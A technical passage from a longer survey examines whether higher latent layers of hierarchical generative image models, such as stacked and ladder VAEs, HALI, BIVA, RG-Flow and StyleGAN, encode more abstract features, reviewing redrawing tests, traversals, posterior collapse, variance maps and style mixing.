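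The shares in the linear model add up to the total variance, but in a real network they may not, because layers can interact. Suppose the output is the product $e_3 e_1$, where the top noise $e_3$ sets the contrast of a pattern and the bottom noise $e_1$ sets the pattern. The output has variance 1. Redrawing either noise while keeping the other fixed also gives a variance of 1 on average, so each layer seems to account for all of the variance.

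### Keeping the upper layers and redrawing everything below

Another version of the test keeps the top layer, or the top few, and redraws all the layers below. The kept layers determine whatever the resulting images have in common. This version is closer to the definition of an abstract feature as one that stays the same while details change. If the top layer encodes identity, the images should show the same person, with lighting and loose strands of hair that vary from image to image.

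In the linear example, keeping the top layer leaves a variance of 0.34, and keeping the top two leaves 0.19. The drop at each step is the contribution of the layer just added. These drops always sum to the total variance, even when layers interact, but they can attribute an interaction between two layers to only one of them. For the product $e_3 e_1$, keeping the top layer's noise doesn't reduce the average variance, so the bottom layer gets the whole contribution, whereas redrawing one layer at a time credits both layers with the full amount.

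Willetts, Miscouridou and colleagues (2020), in *Relaxed-Responsibility Hierarchical Discrete VAEs*, combined the two versions. Their latent variables take values from a fixed list, so there is no Gaussian noise to keep. They held the layers above the one under test fixed, redrew that layer repeatedly, and set each layer below to its most probable value, which in a Gaussian model would mean setting the noise there to zero. This keeps random detail from the lower layers out of the comparison, but the pictures then show the tested layer's effect only when those layers take their most probable values. With photographs of house numbers, redrawing the second-lowest of five layers seemed to change the digit, and a classifier trained on that layer supported this.

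### Starting from a real image

All of these tests can start from noise drawn from the prior or from an encoder's code for a real photograph. Starting from the prior shows how the model behaves when it generates images, while starting from a photograph shows what each layer stores about the data. The results can differ a good deal. Willetts and colleagues trained single-layer models on pictures that were each a single solid colour. The models reconstructed these pictures well, but samples from the prior were patchworks of many colours. In such a model, a redraw from the prior would show variation that no real picture has.

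*Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) describes a test on an invertible network, in which every image has exactly one latent code. The test kept a photograph's higher-level latent variables and redrew the rest, keeping half of all the variables at first and only 6.25 per cent by the end. If the highest-level variables were abstract, the final images should have shown different examples of the same kind of thing. Instead, the kept variables seemed to work "more on a graphic level" than on the level of concepts. The paper suggests that this was probably because the network relied heavily on convolution, which ties each latent variable to a neighbourhood of the image.

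One can also measure how much of the photograph survives. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* does this for a 29-layer stacked VAE trained on small colour photographs. The paper took the top layers from the encoder, sampled the rest from the prior, and compared the result with the original using a structural similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The codes in roughly the top five layers carried little or no information about the photograph. Similarity rose from 0.6 to 0.8 between the fifth and tenth layers from the top.

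However, a low score could mean either that the top layers are empty or that they are very abstract. If they encoded only "a cat", the test would return a different cat in a different pose, which would also score badly. The same paper found that only 7.1 per cent of the model's latent variables responded noticeably to the input image, which suggests that much of its capacity was unused. That makes empty top layers the likelier explanation here, but the similarity score alone could not have shown this.

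### Moving one dimension at a time

Redrawing a layer changes all its dimensions at once, so if one unit controlled gender and another controlled glasses, the images would vary in both. A traversal separates these effects by moving a single latent dimension through a range of values and generating an image at each step.

*Hierarchical Adversarially Learned Inference* (Belghazi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) uses traversals to argue that higher layers are more abstract. Its model, HALI, is a GAN with an encoder and two layers of random latent variables. The discriminator classifies each combination of an image and its latent codes as produced by either the encoder or the generator. For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the upper code is a list of 256 numbers, and the lower code is 64 feature maps, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers.

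One experiment tested the upper layer by drawing a code from the prior and scaling one component at a time by factors from −3 to 3. To test the lower layer, it kept the upper code fixed and scaled one whole feature map at a time. Scaling upper components changed high-level properties such as gender, while scaling lower maps changed the picture's saturation or the lip colour.

The caption to their pictures gives a slightly different procedure, in which values from −3 to 3 replace the chosen entry. Replacement gives every component the same range, whereas with scaling the range depends on the starting value. Scaling moves a component that starts at 0.1 only between −0.3 and 0.3, so that component might appear to do nothing. A component that starts at 2 moves between −6 and 6, far beyond what the prior normally produces.

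A bigger problem is how Belghazi and colleagues chose the examples. They show two traversals for each layer, and in the caption they describe the varied entry as "relevant". They don't report how many of the 256 components and 64 maps had a recognisable effect, or whether some lower maps changed the whole face or some upper components changed only a detail. The examples show that such features exist in each layer, but not that they are typical.

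They also did not measure the changes in the traversals. They trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes, such as hair or expression, but applied it to reconstructions of real photographs. It achieved 91 per cent of its original-photograph accuracy on images regenerated from the lower code and 86 per cent on those regenerated from the upper code. The upper code is 64 times smaller, so it preserved these attributes efficiently. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, reconstructions from the upper code usually showed a different member of the same class. This is better evidence of abstraction than the traversals because the category stayed the same while the details changed, although this was also judged by eye. Running the classifier on the traversals could have shown whether upper components changed gender without changing the other attributes.

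HALI is also a Markov model, so its lower code must contain gender too. If gender is spread over many feature maps, scaling one map at a time will not reveal it. A traversal can show that a dimension controls a feature, but it can't show that a layer lacks one.

Belghazi and colleagues also edited real photographs by changing one entry in the upper code. They calculated how this shifted the prediction for the lower code, then applied the same shift to the photograph's actual lower code. The terms in their printed formula cancel to leave only the new prediction, but the surrounding steps suggest that they intended to apply the shift. As in redrawing with fixed noise, the prediction changes while the difference between it and the lower code stays the same.

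The edits added smiles and glasses and changed people's hair colour. So hair colour was in the upper layer and lip colour was in the lower one, although neither seems more abstract than the other. Size can't fully explain the difference, because although hair covers more of a portrait than lips do, saturation affects the entire picture and appeared in the lower layer.

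## Stacked and ladder-shaped autoencoders give different answers

In 2017 Zhao and colleagues applied the redrawing test to a stacked VAE with three latent layers, which they trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On both datasets, redrawing the noise at the top layer changed almost everything about the image, while redrawing it at the middle or bottom layer made only very small local changes. They did not find that different layers controlled different features, with the top layer controlling the digit, for example, and the lower layers controlling its slant and the thickness of the pen.

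They then trained a ladder-shaped autoencoder and found that each layer controlled something different. So whether higher layers are more abstract seems to depend on how the layers are connected. Zhao and colleagues explained the stacked model's failure with a theorem about its bottom layer and an argument about Gaussian noise.

### The theorem about the bottom layer

The theorem applies to a stacked VAE with the Markov factorisation, in which each layer depends only on the one directly above. If training were perfect, the encoder, the decoder and $z_1$ would be enough to generate correct images.

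1. Average the ELBO over the data. Because $p(x,z) = p(z \mid x)\,p(x)$, the average splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{data}}[\mathrm{ELBO}] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{data}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{data}\,\|\,p) - H(p_{data}).$$

2. The last term is the entropy of the data, which training can't change, and neither divergence can be negative. The maximum is therefore $-H(p_{data})$, and the model reaches it only when $p(x) = p_{data}(x)$ and $q(z \mid x) = p(z \mid x)$.

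3. Here $z$ stands for all the layers together. If the encoder is right about all of them jointly, it is right about the bottom one, so $q(z_1 \mid x) = p(z_1 \mid x)$.

4. Now alternate between the encoder and the decoder:

$$z_1^{(t)} \sim q(z_1 \mid x^{(t)}), \qquad x^{(t+1)} \sim p(x \mid z_1^{(t)}).$$

If $x^{(t)}$ comes from the data distribution, the pair $(x^{(t)}, z_1^{(t)})$ has the distribution $p_{data}(x)\,q(z_1 \mid x) = p(x, z_1)$. Drawing a new image $x^{(t+1)}$ from $p(x \mid z_1^{(t)})$ gives a pair $(x^{(t+1)}, z_1^{(t)})$ with the same distribution, so $x^{(t+1)}$ also follows $p_{data}$.

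5. Suppose the chain is ergodic, which means roughly that it can get from any image to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. It then has only one distribution that it leaves unchanged, and it converges to that distribution from any starting point. By step 4, that distribution is $p_{data}$.

The chain never uses $z_2, \dots, z_L$. Zhao and colleagues also ran it on their three-layer MNIST model. Although the model was not perfectly trained, the digits looked about as good as those from ancestral sampling through all three layers.

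This is consistent with the redrawing test, in which the top layer determined nearly everything about the digit, because the theorem is about the value of $z_1$, while the test is about the noise added there. The value of $z_1$ includes the information passed down from the upper layers, so it can specify the whole digit even if the noise at that layer contributes almost nothing.

### What the theorem leaves open

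The theorem assumes an optimum that real training may not come close to. *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) makes this objection and tests whether stacking helps in practice. Child took a 48-layer VAE for small photographs and made groups of neighbouring layers independent of each other, which reduced the effective depth but kept the number of parameters at 41 million. The test loss fell from 4.30 with an effective depth of 3 to 3.95 with all 48 layers. In a blog post about their paper, Zhao and colleagues accept that stacking seems to improve the ELBO. The upper layers of trained models are therefore useful, although a better ELBO doesn't show what they represent.

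The chain also needs the encoder, which ordinary generation doesn't use. Child points out that the chain may take unacceptably long to converge, because the bottom layer of an image model can have thousands of variables. It is slowest when $z_1$ records the image accurately. Suppose the image is a single Gaussian number whose correlation with $z_1$ is 0.999. Successive images then have a correlation of about 0.998, and the correlation with the starting image takes about 350 rounds to fall to one half. The chain that Zhao and colleagues published shows long runs of the same digit. The upper layers avoid this problem because they let the model draw a fresh $z_1$ in a single pass.

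Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker result for models in which every layer feeds the decoder directly. For these models, the chain draws all the layers from the encoder, so it still requires the upper layers but not the learned distributions that link the layers.

The most important objection is that a redundant layer can still be abstract. In an ideally hierarchical model of digits, the top layer would pick the digit, the middle layer a style of handwriting, and the bottom layer the exact path of the pen. The decoder needs only the path of the pen, so the theorem applies to this model too, yet its top layer is clearly abstract. Similarly, every later layer of an image classifier computes its features from the first layer, so the first layer contains all the information that the later ones use, yet a dog detector in layer 4 is still abstract.

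The theorem shows that the layers above $z_1$ add no information about the image. This already follows from the Markov factorisation, so the theorem doesn't count against an abstract top layer.

### Objects, parts and Gaussian noise

The second argument bears more directly on abstraction. At the optimum, the encoder and the generator agree on the joint distribution of images and latent variables, so they also agree on how each layer depends on those above:

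$$q(z_\ell \mid z_{\ell+1}, \dots, z_L) = p(z_\ell \mid z_{\ell+1}, \dots, z_L).$$

In most stacked VAEs the right-hand side is Gaussian, so it has a single peak. Zhao and colleagues argue that the distribution of an object's parts, given the object, usually has several. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and others without, but hardly anyone writes half a bar. If the upper layer held the digit and one unit in the layer below held the length of the bar, that unit's distribution would have two peaks for sevens, which a Gaussian couldn't match.

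However, the lower unit could store a number $u$ instead of the length, and the decoder could draw a full bar whenever $u$ is positive and no bar otherwise. If 30 per cent of sevens have a bar, the upper layer can give $u$ a mean of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 1, and a Gaussian then fits exactly. The distribution of bar lengths in the images has two peaks, although the distribution of $u$ has one. So the argument rules out only hierarchies whose codes form separate clusters given the layers above.

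Several Gaussian layers in a row can also produce a distribution with many peaks. Child argues that a deep enough stacked VAE can in principle represent almost any distribution over its latent variables, but acknowledges that Gaussian noise limits this in practice.

The Gaussian assumption may well make a hierarchy harder to learn, but the experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't separate it from other causes, which would require changing only the noise. The model by Willetts and colleagues, whose latent variables take values from a fixed list, is some evidence that the assumption matters, because redrawing one of its lower layers did seem to change the digit. But it differed from the model of Zhao and colleagues in many other ways.

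### Layers left unused by training

A simpler reason for a poor hierarchy is that training can leave some layers unused. In posterior collapse, the encoder's estimate for a layer matches the prior for every image, so the layer carries no information about the image.

In *Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016) studied stacked VAEs with five layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units, from bottom to top. For each unit, they measured the divergence between the encoder's estimate and the prior, which is zero when the unit is unused. In an ordinary stacked VAE trained on MNIST, every layer above the second had collapsed to the prior. They suggest that the penalty in the ELBO pulls units towards the prior before they have learned anything useful, and that training can't reactivate them afterwards.

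Phasing in the penalty over the first 200 passes through the training data brought one more layer into use, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit. A third change, to the encoder, brought all five layers into use. For each layer, the new encoder combines an estimate computed upward from the image with the prediction from the layer above, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The digits then clustered by class increasingly clearly towards the top layer, although the model had never seen the labels.

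This is evidence for an abstract top layer in a stacked model, but it is weaker than it looks because Sønderby and colleagues judged the clustering from plots of two principal components. Two components usually capture much more of the variation in a 4-unit layer than in a 64-unit layer, so clusters would be easier to see at the top even if both layers separated the classes equally well. Zhao and colleagues object that the new encoder doesn't change the generative model, so their arguments still apply. But if changing only the encoder and the training can get the model to use its upper layers, the generative model can't be the whole problem.

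The unused layers in the two studies were also at opposite ends. The ordinary VAE that Sønderby and colleagues trained used its lower layers, while its top layer collapsed. In Zhao and colleagues' test, redrawing the top layer changed nearly everything, whereas redrawing a collapsed layer would have changed nothing. Zhao and colleagues had also phased in the penalty, which may partly explain the difference. Another possible cause is that their network kept the standard deviation of the noise in the two lower layers below 1 but put no limit on the means, which makes it easy for the top layer to dominate.

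Collapse can also result from the variance chosen for the decoder's output noise, which has nothing to do with abstraction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, showed that a VAE collapses when this variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the data along its most variable direction. The decoder can then treat all the variation in the data as noise, which leaves the latent variables nothing to explain. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that in deep models the risk of collapse grows with each higher layer, because uncertainty about the latent variables spreads upward.

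Even when the upper layers are in use, training does little to make them represent categories. Bachman (2016), in *An Architecture for Deep, Hierarchical Generative Models*, observes that the penalty for mistaking a cat for a dog is very small when spread over thousands of pixels, whereas the penalty for misplacing a single edge can be very large. Bachman's own model, which gave every latent layer a direct path to the output, was trained on handwritten characters without labels. Its topmost latent variables sorted the characters into groups that resembled classes.

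### The ladder-shaped decoder

Zhao and colleagues responded to their results by giving up stacking. In their variational ladder autoencoder (VLAE), the codes $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are all independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and they enter the decoder at different depths:

$$\tilde z_L = f_L(z_L), \qquad \tilde z_\ell = f_\ell(\tilde z_{\ell+1},\, z_\ell) \quad (\ell = L-1, \dots, 1), \qquad x \sim r\big(x;\, f_0(\tilde z_1)\big).$$

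Each $f$ is a deterministic neural network, and $r$ is a Gaussian with fixed variance centred on the image that $f_0$ produces. The top code $z_L$ passes through every network on its way to the image, but $z_1$ passes through only the last two. The encoder mirrors this by sending the image through a series of networks and computing $z_1$ after the first, $z_2$ after the second, and so on. Training maximises the ELBO of an ordinary VAE with a single latent layer, since the codes form one long vector that the designers have divided into groups.

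The design informally assumes that a more abstract code requires a more expressive network, both to compute it from the image and to turn it back into an image while the other codes stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues use depth as a rough measure of expressiveness.

This constraint works in only one direction. A shallow path may be unable to turn a code into a choice of digit, but a deep path can easily handle stroke width. The top code's limited size should keep stroke width out of it, because the model reconstructs images best when it uses the top code only for features that no other code can express. This effect should be weaker when the top code is large.

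On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues trained a three-layer VLAE with two numbers in each code. They varied one code across its range while drawing the others at random. The bottom code controlled stroke width, the middle code controlled the width and tilt of the digit, and the top code controlled mostly which digit it was. The separation was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues note that the model generates more zeros than ones when the middle code is set to "wide". Because the codes are independent, the middle code must also influence which digit appears.

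They also trained four-layer models on SVHN and CelebA and redrew one code at a time:

| Code | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Colour scheme | Ambient colour |
| Second | Shape of the same digit | Skin and hair colour |
| Third | Which digit | Whose face |
| Top | General structure of the image | Pose and general structure |

The layers separate these features much more clearly than in the stacked model. But if higher layers were more abstract, we would expect identity to be above pose, since identity is the standard example of what the highest layer of a face model should hold. The order better matches how hard each feature is for the decoder to render. A single number can describe how far a head has turned, but drawing the turned head requires moving almost every part of the face in a complicated way. Changing the ambient colour affects just as many pixels, but a shallow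 network can do it.

### Did the model discover the hierarchy?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the VLAE's architecture to favor putting high-level features in some codes and low-level features in others. The VLAE is therefore poor evidence that layered models in general put abstract features at the top. The designers fixed the order of the depths, but the model still learned which features went to which depth, without any labels marking stroke width as simple or digit identity as complicated.

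In *Learning Multi-layer Latent Variable Model via Variational Optimization of Short Run MCMC*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2019) trained models without an encoder. For each training image, they started from random codes and took about 25 noisy steps towards codes that explained the image better. Using the VLAE's decoder with three layers on SVHN, they found background colour at the bottom, digit identity in the middle and general structure at the top. So this kind of ordering doesn't require the ladder-shaped encoder, and the decoder's shape seems to be enough. They trained stacked models by the same method but reported no redrawing test on them, so it remains unclear whether better inference would also have given a stacked model a hierarchy.

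Cui and colleagues kept this type of decoder and changed the prior:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\big(f(z_1, \dots, z_L)\big)\,p_0(z).$$

Here $p_0$ is the standard Gaussian, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $f$ is a small network that learns which combinations of codes belong together. With this prior, digit identity on SVHN appeared in the top code along with general structure, whereas in the VLAE it was one layer lower. Changing the prior can move a feature, so the order is not entirely due to the depth of the decoder.

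Cui and colleagues also checked the codes without relying on anyone's judgement of the pictures. They ran labelled images through the encoder and trained a small classifier on each layer's code to predict the label. The classifiers' accuracy on test images was:

| Data and model | Bottom | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VLAE | 35.7% | 57.9% | 52.1% | – |
| MNIST, learned prior | 32.6% | 58.3% | 67.6% | – |
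| Fashion-MNIST, VLAE | 52.4% | 35.7% | 83.2% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned prior | 39.3% | 44.8% | 84.3% | – |
| SVHN, VLAE | 22.6% | 27.0% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| SVHN, learned prior | 21.0% | 25.3% | 30.6% | 86.6% |

(Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.) With the learned prior, accuracy rises at every step. In the VLAE it falls at one step on each dataset, which Cui and colleagues count as a failure to separate the levels. On SVHN, however, the VLAE's third code gives the highest accuracy, which matches the pictures from Zhao and colleagues, where that code controlled the digit. On MNIST, the top code had seemed to control the digit in the pictures, but the classifiers predict the digit better from the middle code.

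A high score means that the label is easy to read from a code, but the code may still contain other details. The top code that predicts house numbers with 86.6 per cent accuracy also controls the general structure of the image, and it could contain much more. To test for invariance, one could train similar classifiers to predict colour or slant and see whether their accuracy falls towards the top layer.

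Cui and colleagues also altered an image of a digit so that the encoder would make one of its codes nearly match that of a different digit. When they targeted the bottom code, the model still reconstructed the original digit fairly well, but when they targeted the top code, the reconstruction could become a substantially different digit, which supports the classifier results.

### Very deep stacked models

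Stacked models also became much deeper after 2017, and their designers reported hierarchies in them. *BIVA* (Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stacked VAE with extra connections that skip layers, and reported that different layers captured different aspects of the data, including high-level features. But the stacked VAE in Cui and colleagues' redrawing test was a six-layer BIVA trained on MNIST, and only redrawing its top two layers together made a major difference to the digits.

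In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn and colleagues (2021) tested BIVA on photographs of faces. They took the values of the upper layers from the encoder and let the model predict the lower ones. As they left more layers to the model, a pair of sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared, and a man with long hair became a long-haired woman. Havtorn and colleagues explain that the images drift towards the most common kinds of face. In the second example, the upper layers preserved the length of the hair but not the person's sex, the reverse of what one would expect if they held the more abstract features.

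Child built models with up to 78 layers. Their highest latent variables sit on very coarse grids, down to a single position, and the lower ones sit on finer grids, up to the size of the image. Child ran a similar test on a 62-layer model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, keeping a real photograph's latent variables from the top layer down to a chosen resolution. The first several layers held less than 1 per cent of the latent variables but almost completely determined the global features of the face.

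However, Child drew the remaining latent variables at a low temperature, so the reconstructions show a likely face given the upper layers, but not how much the lower layers could have changed it. The architecture explains part of the result, as in Sharir and colleagues' tree-shaped model, because a latent variable at a single position has to influence the whole image. But the model still had to learn during training to represent a face with so few numbers.

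Whether the top layers contained any information depended on details of the network. In a 73-layer model of small photographs, Child compared two ways of enlarging the grid between resolutions. The top 13 layers carried no information when the network learned how to enlarge the grid, but the first layers all carried information when it copied each value into the larger grid. Removing the residual connections, which add the input of each block to its output, left the top 45 layers with no information. Redrawing the top layer would give opposite results in the first two models, even though they have the same number of layers and training data.

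### How much room each layer gets

The size of each layer also affects what it holds. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, fixed the total number of latent dimensions, $b$, and divided them among $N$ layers so that each layer was $r$ times the size of the one below. Layer $\ell$ then has

$$l_\ell = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{\ell-1}}{1-r^N}$$

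dimensions, rounded to a whole number. They trained three-layer models with different values of $r$ and compared how well each could detect images from a different dataset.

They measured this with a score from Havtorn and colleagues, who had noticed that VAEs can find unfamiliar images more probable than familiar ones. A model trained on clothing needed 0.420 bits per pixel to describe new pictures of clothing, but only 0.317 to describe handwritten digits. Their score is

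$$LLR^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual ELBO and $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ is a version in which the $k$ lowest layers come from the model's prior, given the layers above, while the higher layers still come from the encoder. In their text, Williamson and colleagues describe this the wrong way round, with the higher layers drawn from the prior. The difference matters for what the score means. A high score indicates that the image's upper codes predict its lower codes badly, and not that the upper codes contain a lot of information.

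When Havtorn and colleagues drew only the lowest layer from the prior, the code length rose to 0.476 bits for clothing and 0.601 for digits, so clothing was now more probable. The score separated the two datasets well, with an area under the detection curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the bottom layer learns features, such as edges, that work for many kinds of image, while the upper layers are specific to clothing. The layers differ, but the upper ones may not be very abstract, since a layer that stored templates of common shirts and shoes would also be specific to clothing.

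In Williamson and colleagues' experiments, the best ratio for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.75 for models trained on clothing, 0.5 for digits and 0.25 for small colour photographs. From bottom to top, the layers had 14, 10 and 8 dimensions for clothing, 18, 9 and 5 for digits, and 170, 43 and 11 for photographs. They did not test whether these ratios also give the most abstract top layer.

They did publish reconstructions in which only the top layer came from the encoder and the model filled in the rest. With a ratio of 0.1 on the colour photographs, the top layer had just two dimensions and the reconstructions showed almost nothing of the original. They showed more at a ratio of 0.5, and more still at 0.75. A top layer may therefore keep only the general idea of an image because its designer gave it very few dimensions.

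## Telling local changes from global ones

Many of the results depend on someone looking at rows of pictures and describing what changed. Descriptions like "general structure" and "small local changes" are hard to compare between studies, and a viewer who expects the top layer to control the whole image may conclude too quickly that it does. Researchers have made this judgement more exact in several ways, from the simplest methods, which use only the pixels, to the most demanding, which use outside classifiers that recognise particular features.

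### Variance maps

A variance map shows where in the image a layer has its effect. We redraw the layer $n$ times, keep the noise everywhere else, and compute the variance of each pixel $i$ across the images:

$$V_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(x_i^{(k)} - \bar x_i\big)^2 .$$

Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the $k$-th image, and $\bar x_i$ is its average over all of them.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) published maps of this kind for StyleGAN, which they introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its generator receives a latent code and, at every layer, a separate array of random noise with one value per position. They kept the code fixed, redrew the noise 100 times, and plotted the standard deviation of each pixel. The hair, the outline of the head, parts of the background and the reflections in the eyes varied most. The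 person's identity and pose stayed the same.

A small example shows why the map is more useful than a total. In a grey picture of a face, 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, one layer opens or closes the mouth, which covers 20 by 20 pixels. Each of those 400 pixels has brightness 0.2 when the mouth is open and 0.6 when it is closed, with equal probability, so its variance is 0.04. The other 9,600 pixels don't vary when only this layer changes. A second layer sets the lighting by adding the same random amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so each pixel's variance from lighting is 0.0016.

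Averaged over the whole picture, both variances are 0.0016, but the map for the mouth is a small bright patch and the map for the lighting is an even grey. To turn a map into a single number, we can scale it to sum to 1 and compute its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Then $e^H$ is the effective number of pixels that vary, which is 400 for the mouth and 10,000 for the lighting. *Loc-VAE* (2022), which introduced a VAE for brain scans, uses the entropy of a difference image during training to penalize latent dimensions that affect a wide area.

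Now suppose that a third layer controls film grain, which varies independently in every pixel with a variance of 0.0016. Its map is identical to the map for lighting. The difference is that lighting changes all the pixels together, and a variance map ignores whether pixels change together. We can detect this by shrinking the images before we measure the variance, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels independent changes and preserves shared ones. If the mouth lines up with the blocks of pixels that we average, the share of the original variance that survives is:

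| Change | Shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels | Shrunk to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 100% | 4% |
| Lighting | 100% | 100% |
| Grain | 1% | 0.01% |

*Diverse super-resolution with pretrained deep hiererarchical VAEs* (2022) proposes a test of this kind for Child's very deep VAE. The test keeps the first $k$ groups of latent variables, redraws the rest, and measures how much the resulting samples differ after shrinking them by various factors. If the samples are nearly identical after shrinking, the first $k$ groups have fixed the coarse content of the image.

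Movement is harder to identify from a map of pixel variance. When a head turns slightly, the middle of a cheek barely changes in appearance, and most of the variance appears along edges. The map could then look like one for a change of hair and outline, even though the whole head has moved. Pixel variance also can't show that an open mouth and a closed mouth are two states of the same feature, so someone still has to look at the images used to make the map.

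### Receptive fields in RG-Flow

A variance map describes a whole layer, so it can't show whether a layer that changes the entire face does so through one global variable or many local ones. In *RG-Flow*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2020) made a separate map for each latent variable. Their model is an invertible network, like Real NVP. Each level, starting with the one nearest the image, transforms small patches of its input, stores three quarters of the resulting numbers as its latent variables, and passes the rest to the level above. The top level stores everything it receives. Running the steps in reverse generates an image.

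They define the receptive field of a latent variable $z_l$ as

$$RF_l = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_l}\right|_c ,$$

where $G$ is the generator. The derivative measures how much each pixel changes when $z_l$ changes very slightly. The bars add up the absolute changes in the three colour channels, and the expectation averages the result over random latent codes.

A map for a single latent variable is useful only if that variable means something on its own. With the usual Gaussian prior it may not, because rotating the latent space leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no set of axes is favored over another. Hu and colleagues therefore used a Laplace distribution, whose sharper peak and heavier tails break this symmetry.

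Hu and colleagues trained the model on photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. At the lowest level the receptive fields were small dots. One level up they had the shape of an eyebrow, an eye or a mouth, and at the next level they covered a pair of eyebrows or a facial expression. At the top level each one covered the whole image. Most latent variables had hardly any effect, so they averaged each receptive field over its pixels and concentrated on variables whose average was above 1.

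Of the 48 variables at the top level, 30 had visible effects. Hu and colleagues found a clear meaning for six of these: gender, emotion, the angle of the light, the direction of the head, hair colour and skin colour. The other 24 changed the face in ways that didn't match any feature they could name. The size of a receptive field also reveals little about abstraction, since gender and the angle of the light both have fields that cover the picture.

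The fields grow towards the top partly because of how the network is connected, as in the tree-shaped model of Sharir and colleagues. But the model had to learn the eyebrow shape of a field, since the connections don't require it. When Hu and colleagues computed receptive fields for Real NVP, whose connections don't confine each variable to one region, they found no such parts at the lower levels.

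Hu and colleagues' most informative experiment used artificial pictures of 16 coloured ovals in a four-by-four grid. In one dataset, all the ovals in a picture had almost the same colour, but each pointed in its own direction. In the other, they all pointed the same way, but each had its own colour. A separate model was trained on each dataset. In the first model, changing a high-level variable recoloured every oval, and changing a low-level variable rotated just one. In the second, a high-level variable rotated every oval, and a low-level variable recoloured just one.

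Colour was therefore at the top in one model and near the bottom in the other, although it is the same property in both datasets. Its level depended on how much of the picture shared the same colour. This is good evidence that RG-Flow separates global features from local ones, but it also means that a feature's level in such a model may have nothing to do with how abstract it is.

### Nearest neighbours under each layer's code

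Another approach compares the codes of real images instead of examining generated ones. For each photograph, we find the photographs with the closest codes in one layer, then repeat the search in the next layer. Neighbours should share whatever the code stores and differ in whatever it leaves out. The method therefore tests invariance directly, unlike a variance map.

In *Decontextualized Learning for Interpretable Hierarchical Representations of Visual Patterns*, Etheredge, Schartl and Jordan (2020) trained variational ladder autoencoders with four codes of ten numbers each to study the colouring of butterflies and guppies. They published the nearest neighbours of eight random butterflies under each code. In the bottom code, the neighbours had similar colours. In the higher codes, they had similar wing patterns and shapes. Some butterflies had very different neighbours from one code to another.

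Etheredge and colleagues showed this comparison only in pictures. They could have scored each layer by counting how many neighbours belonged to the same species and measuring how far apart their average colours were. They did publish a related score, which measures how specifically the numbers in a code relate to known classes and has a maximum of 1. For butterfly species, it was 0.64, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.88 from the bottom code to the top, though they note that using a single set of classes overestimates it. They also found that features were strongly correlated between the codes, so two layers could give similar neighbours either because both store the same feature or because they store different features that tend to occur together in nature.

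They were wary of interpreting traversals by eye, because biologists have no labels for most of these patterns and people may notice only the changes that stand out to them. So they moved one latent variable in small steps and summed the gradients along the way to find which pixels it influenced. One variable in the guppy model's bottom code controlled the intensity of the green patches. One in a higher code of the butterfly model controlled the size of the yellow patches on the lower wings relative to those on the upper wings, and had no effect on butterflies without such patches. A variance map would show that both areas change, but not that one grows as the other shrinks. Averaging the map over many species might make the effect almost disappear.

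### StyleGAN's layer-wise codes

Pixel maps and neighbours leave it to a viewer to name the feature that changed. StyleGAN became the main test case for doing this automatically, because its generator takes a latent input at every layer. A small network converts the random code $z$ into a second code $w$, and layer $\ell$ receives

$$y^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} w + b^{(\ell)} ,$$

where training sets the matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ and the vector $b^{(\ell)}$. Karras and colleagues call $y^{(\ell)}$ the layer's style. The layer first rescales each of its feature maps to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then uses the style to give it a new mean and scale. The next layer's rescaling erases these values, so each style directly controls only one step of the computation.

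Normally every layer uses the same $w$. To see what the layers control, Karras and colleagues generated two faces, then regenerated the first using the second face's $w$ in some of the layers. Doing this in the layers furthest from the image, whose feature maps are 4 by 4 or 8 by 8, transferred the second face's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and any glasses. The middle layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The layers nearest the image transferred mainly the colour scheme and very fine texture.

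Training encouraged this separation by switching from one code to another at a random layer for some of the training images, so the generator couldn't depend on neighbouring layers having matching styles. Karras and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. With four codes mixed in each picture, the distance was 17.41 for a model trained without switching and 9.03 for one trained with switching in 90 per cent of its training images.

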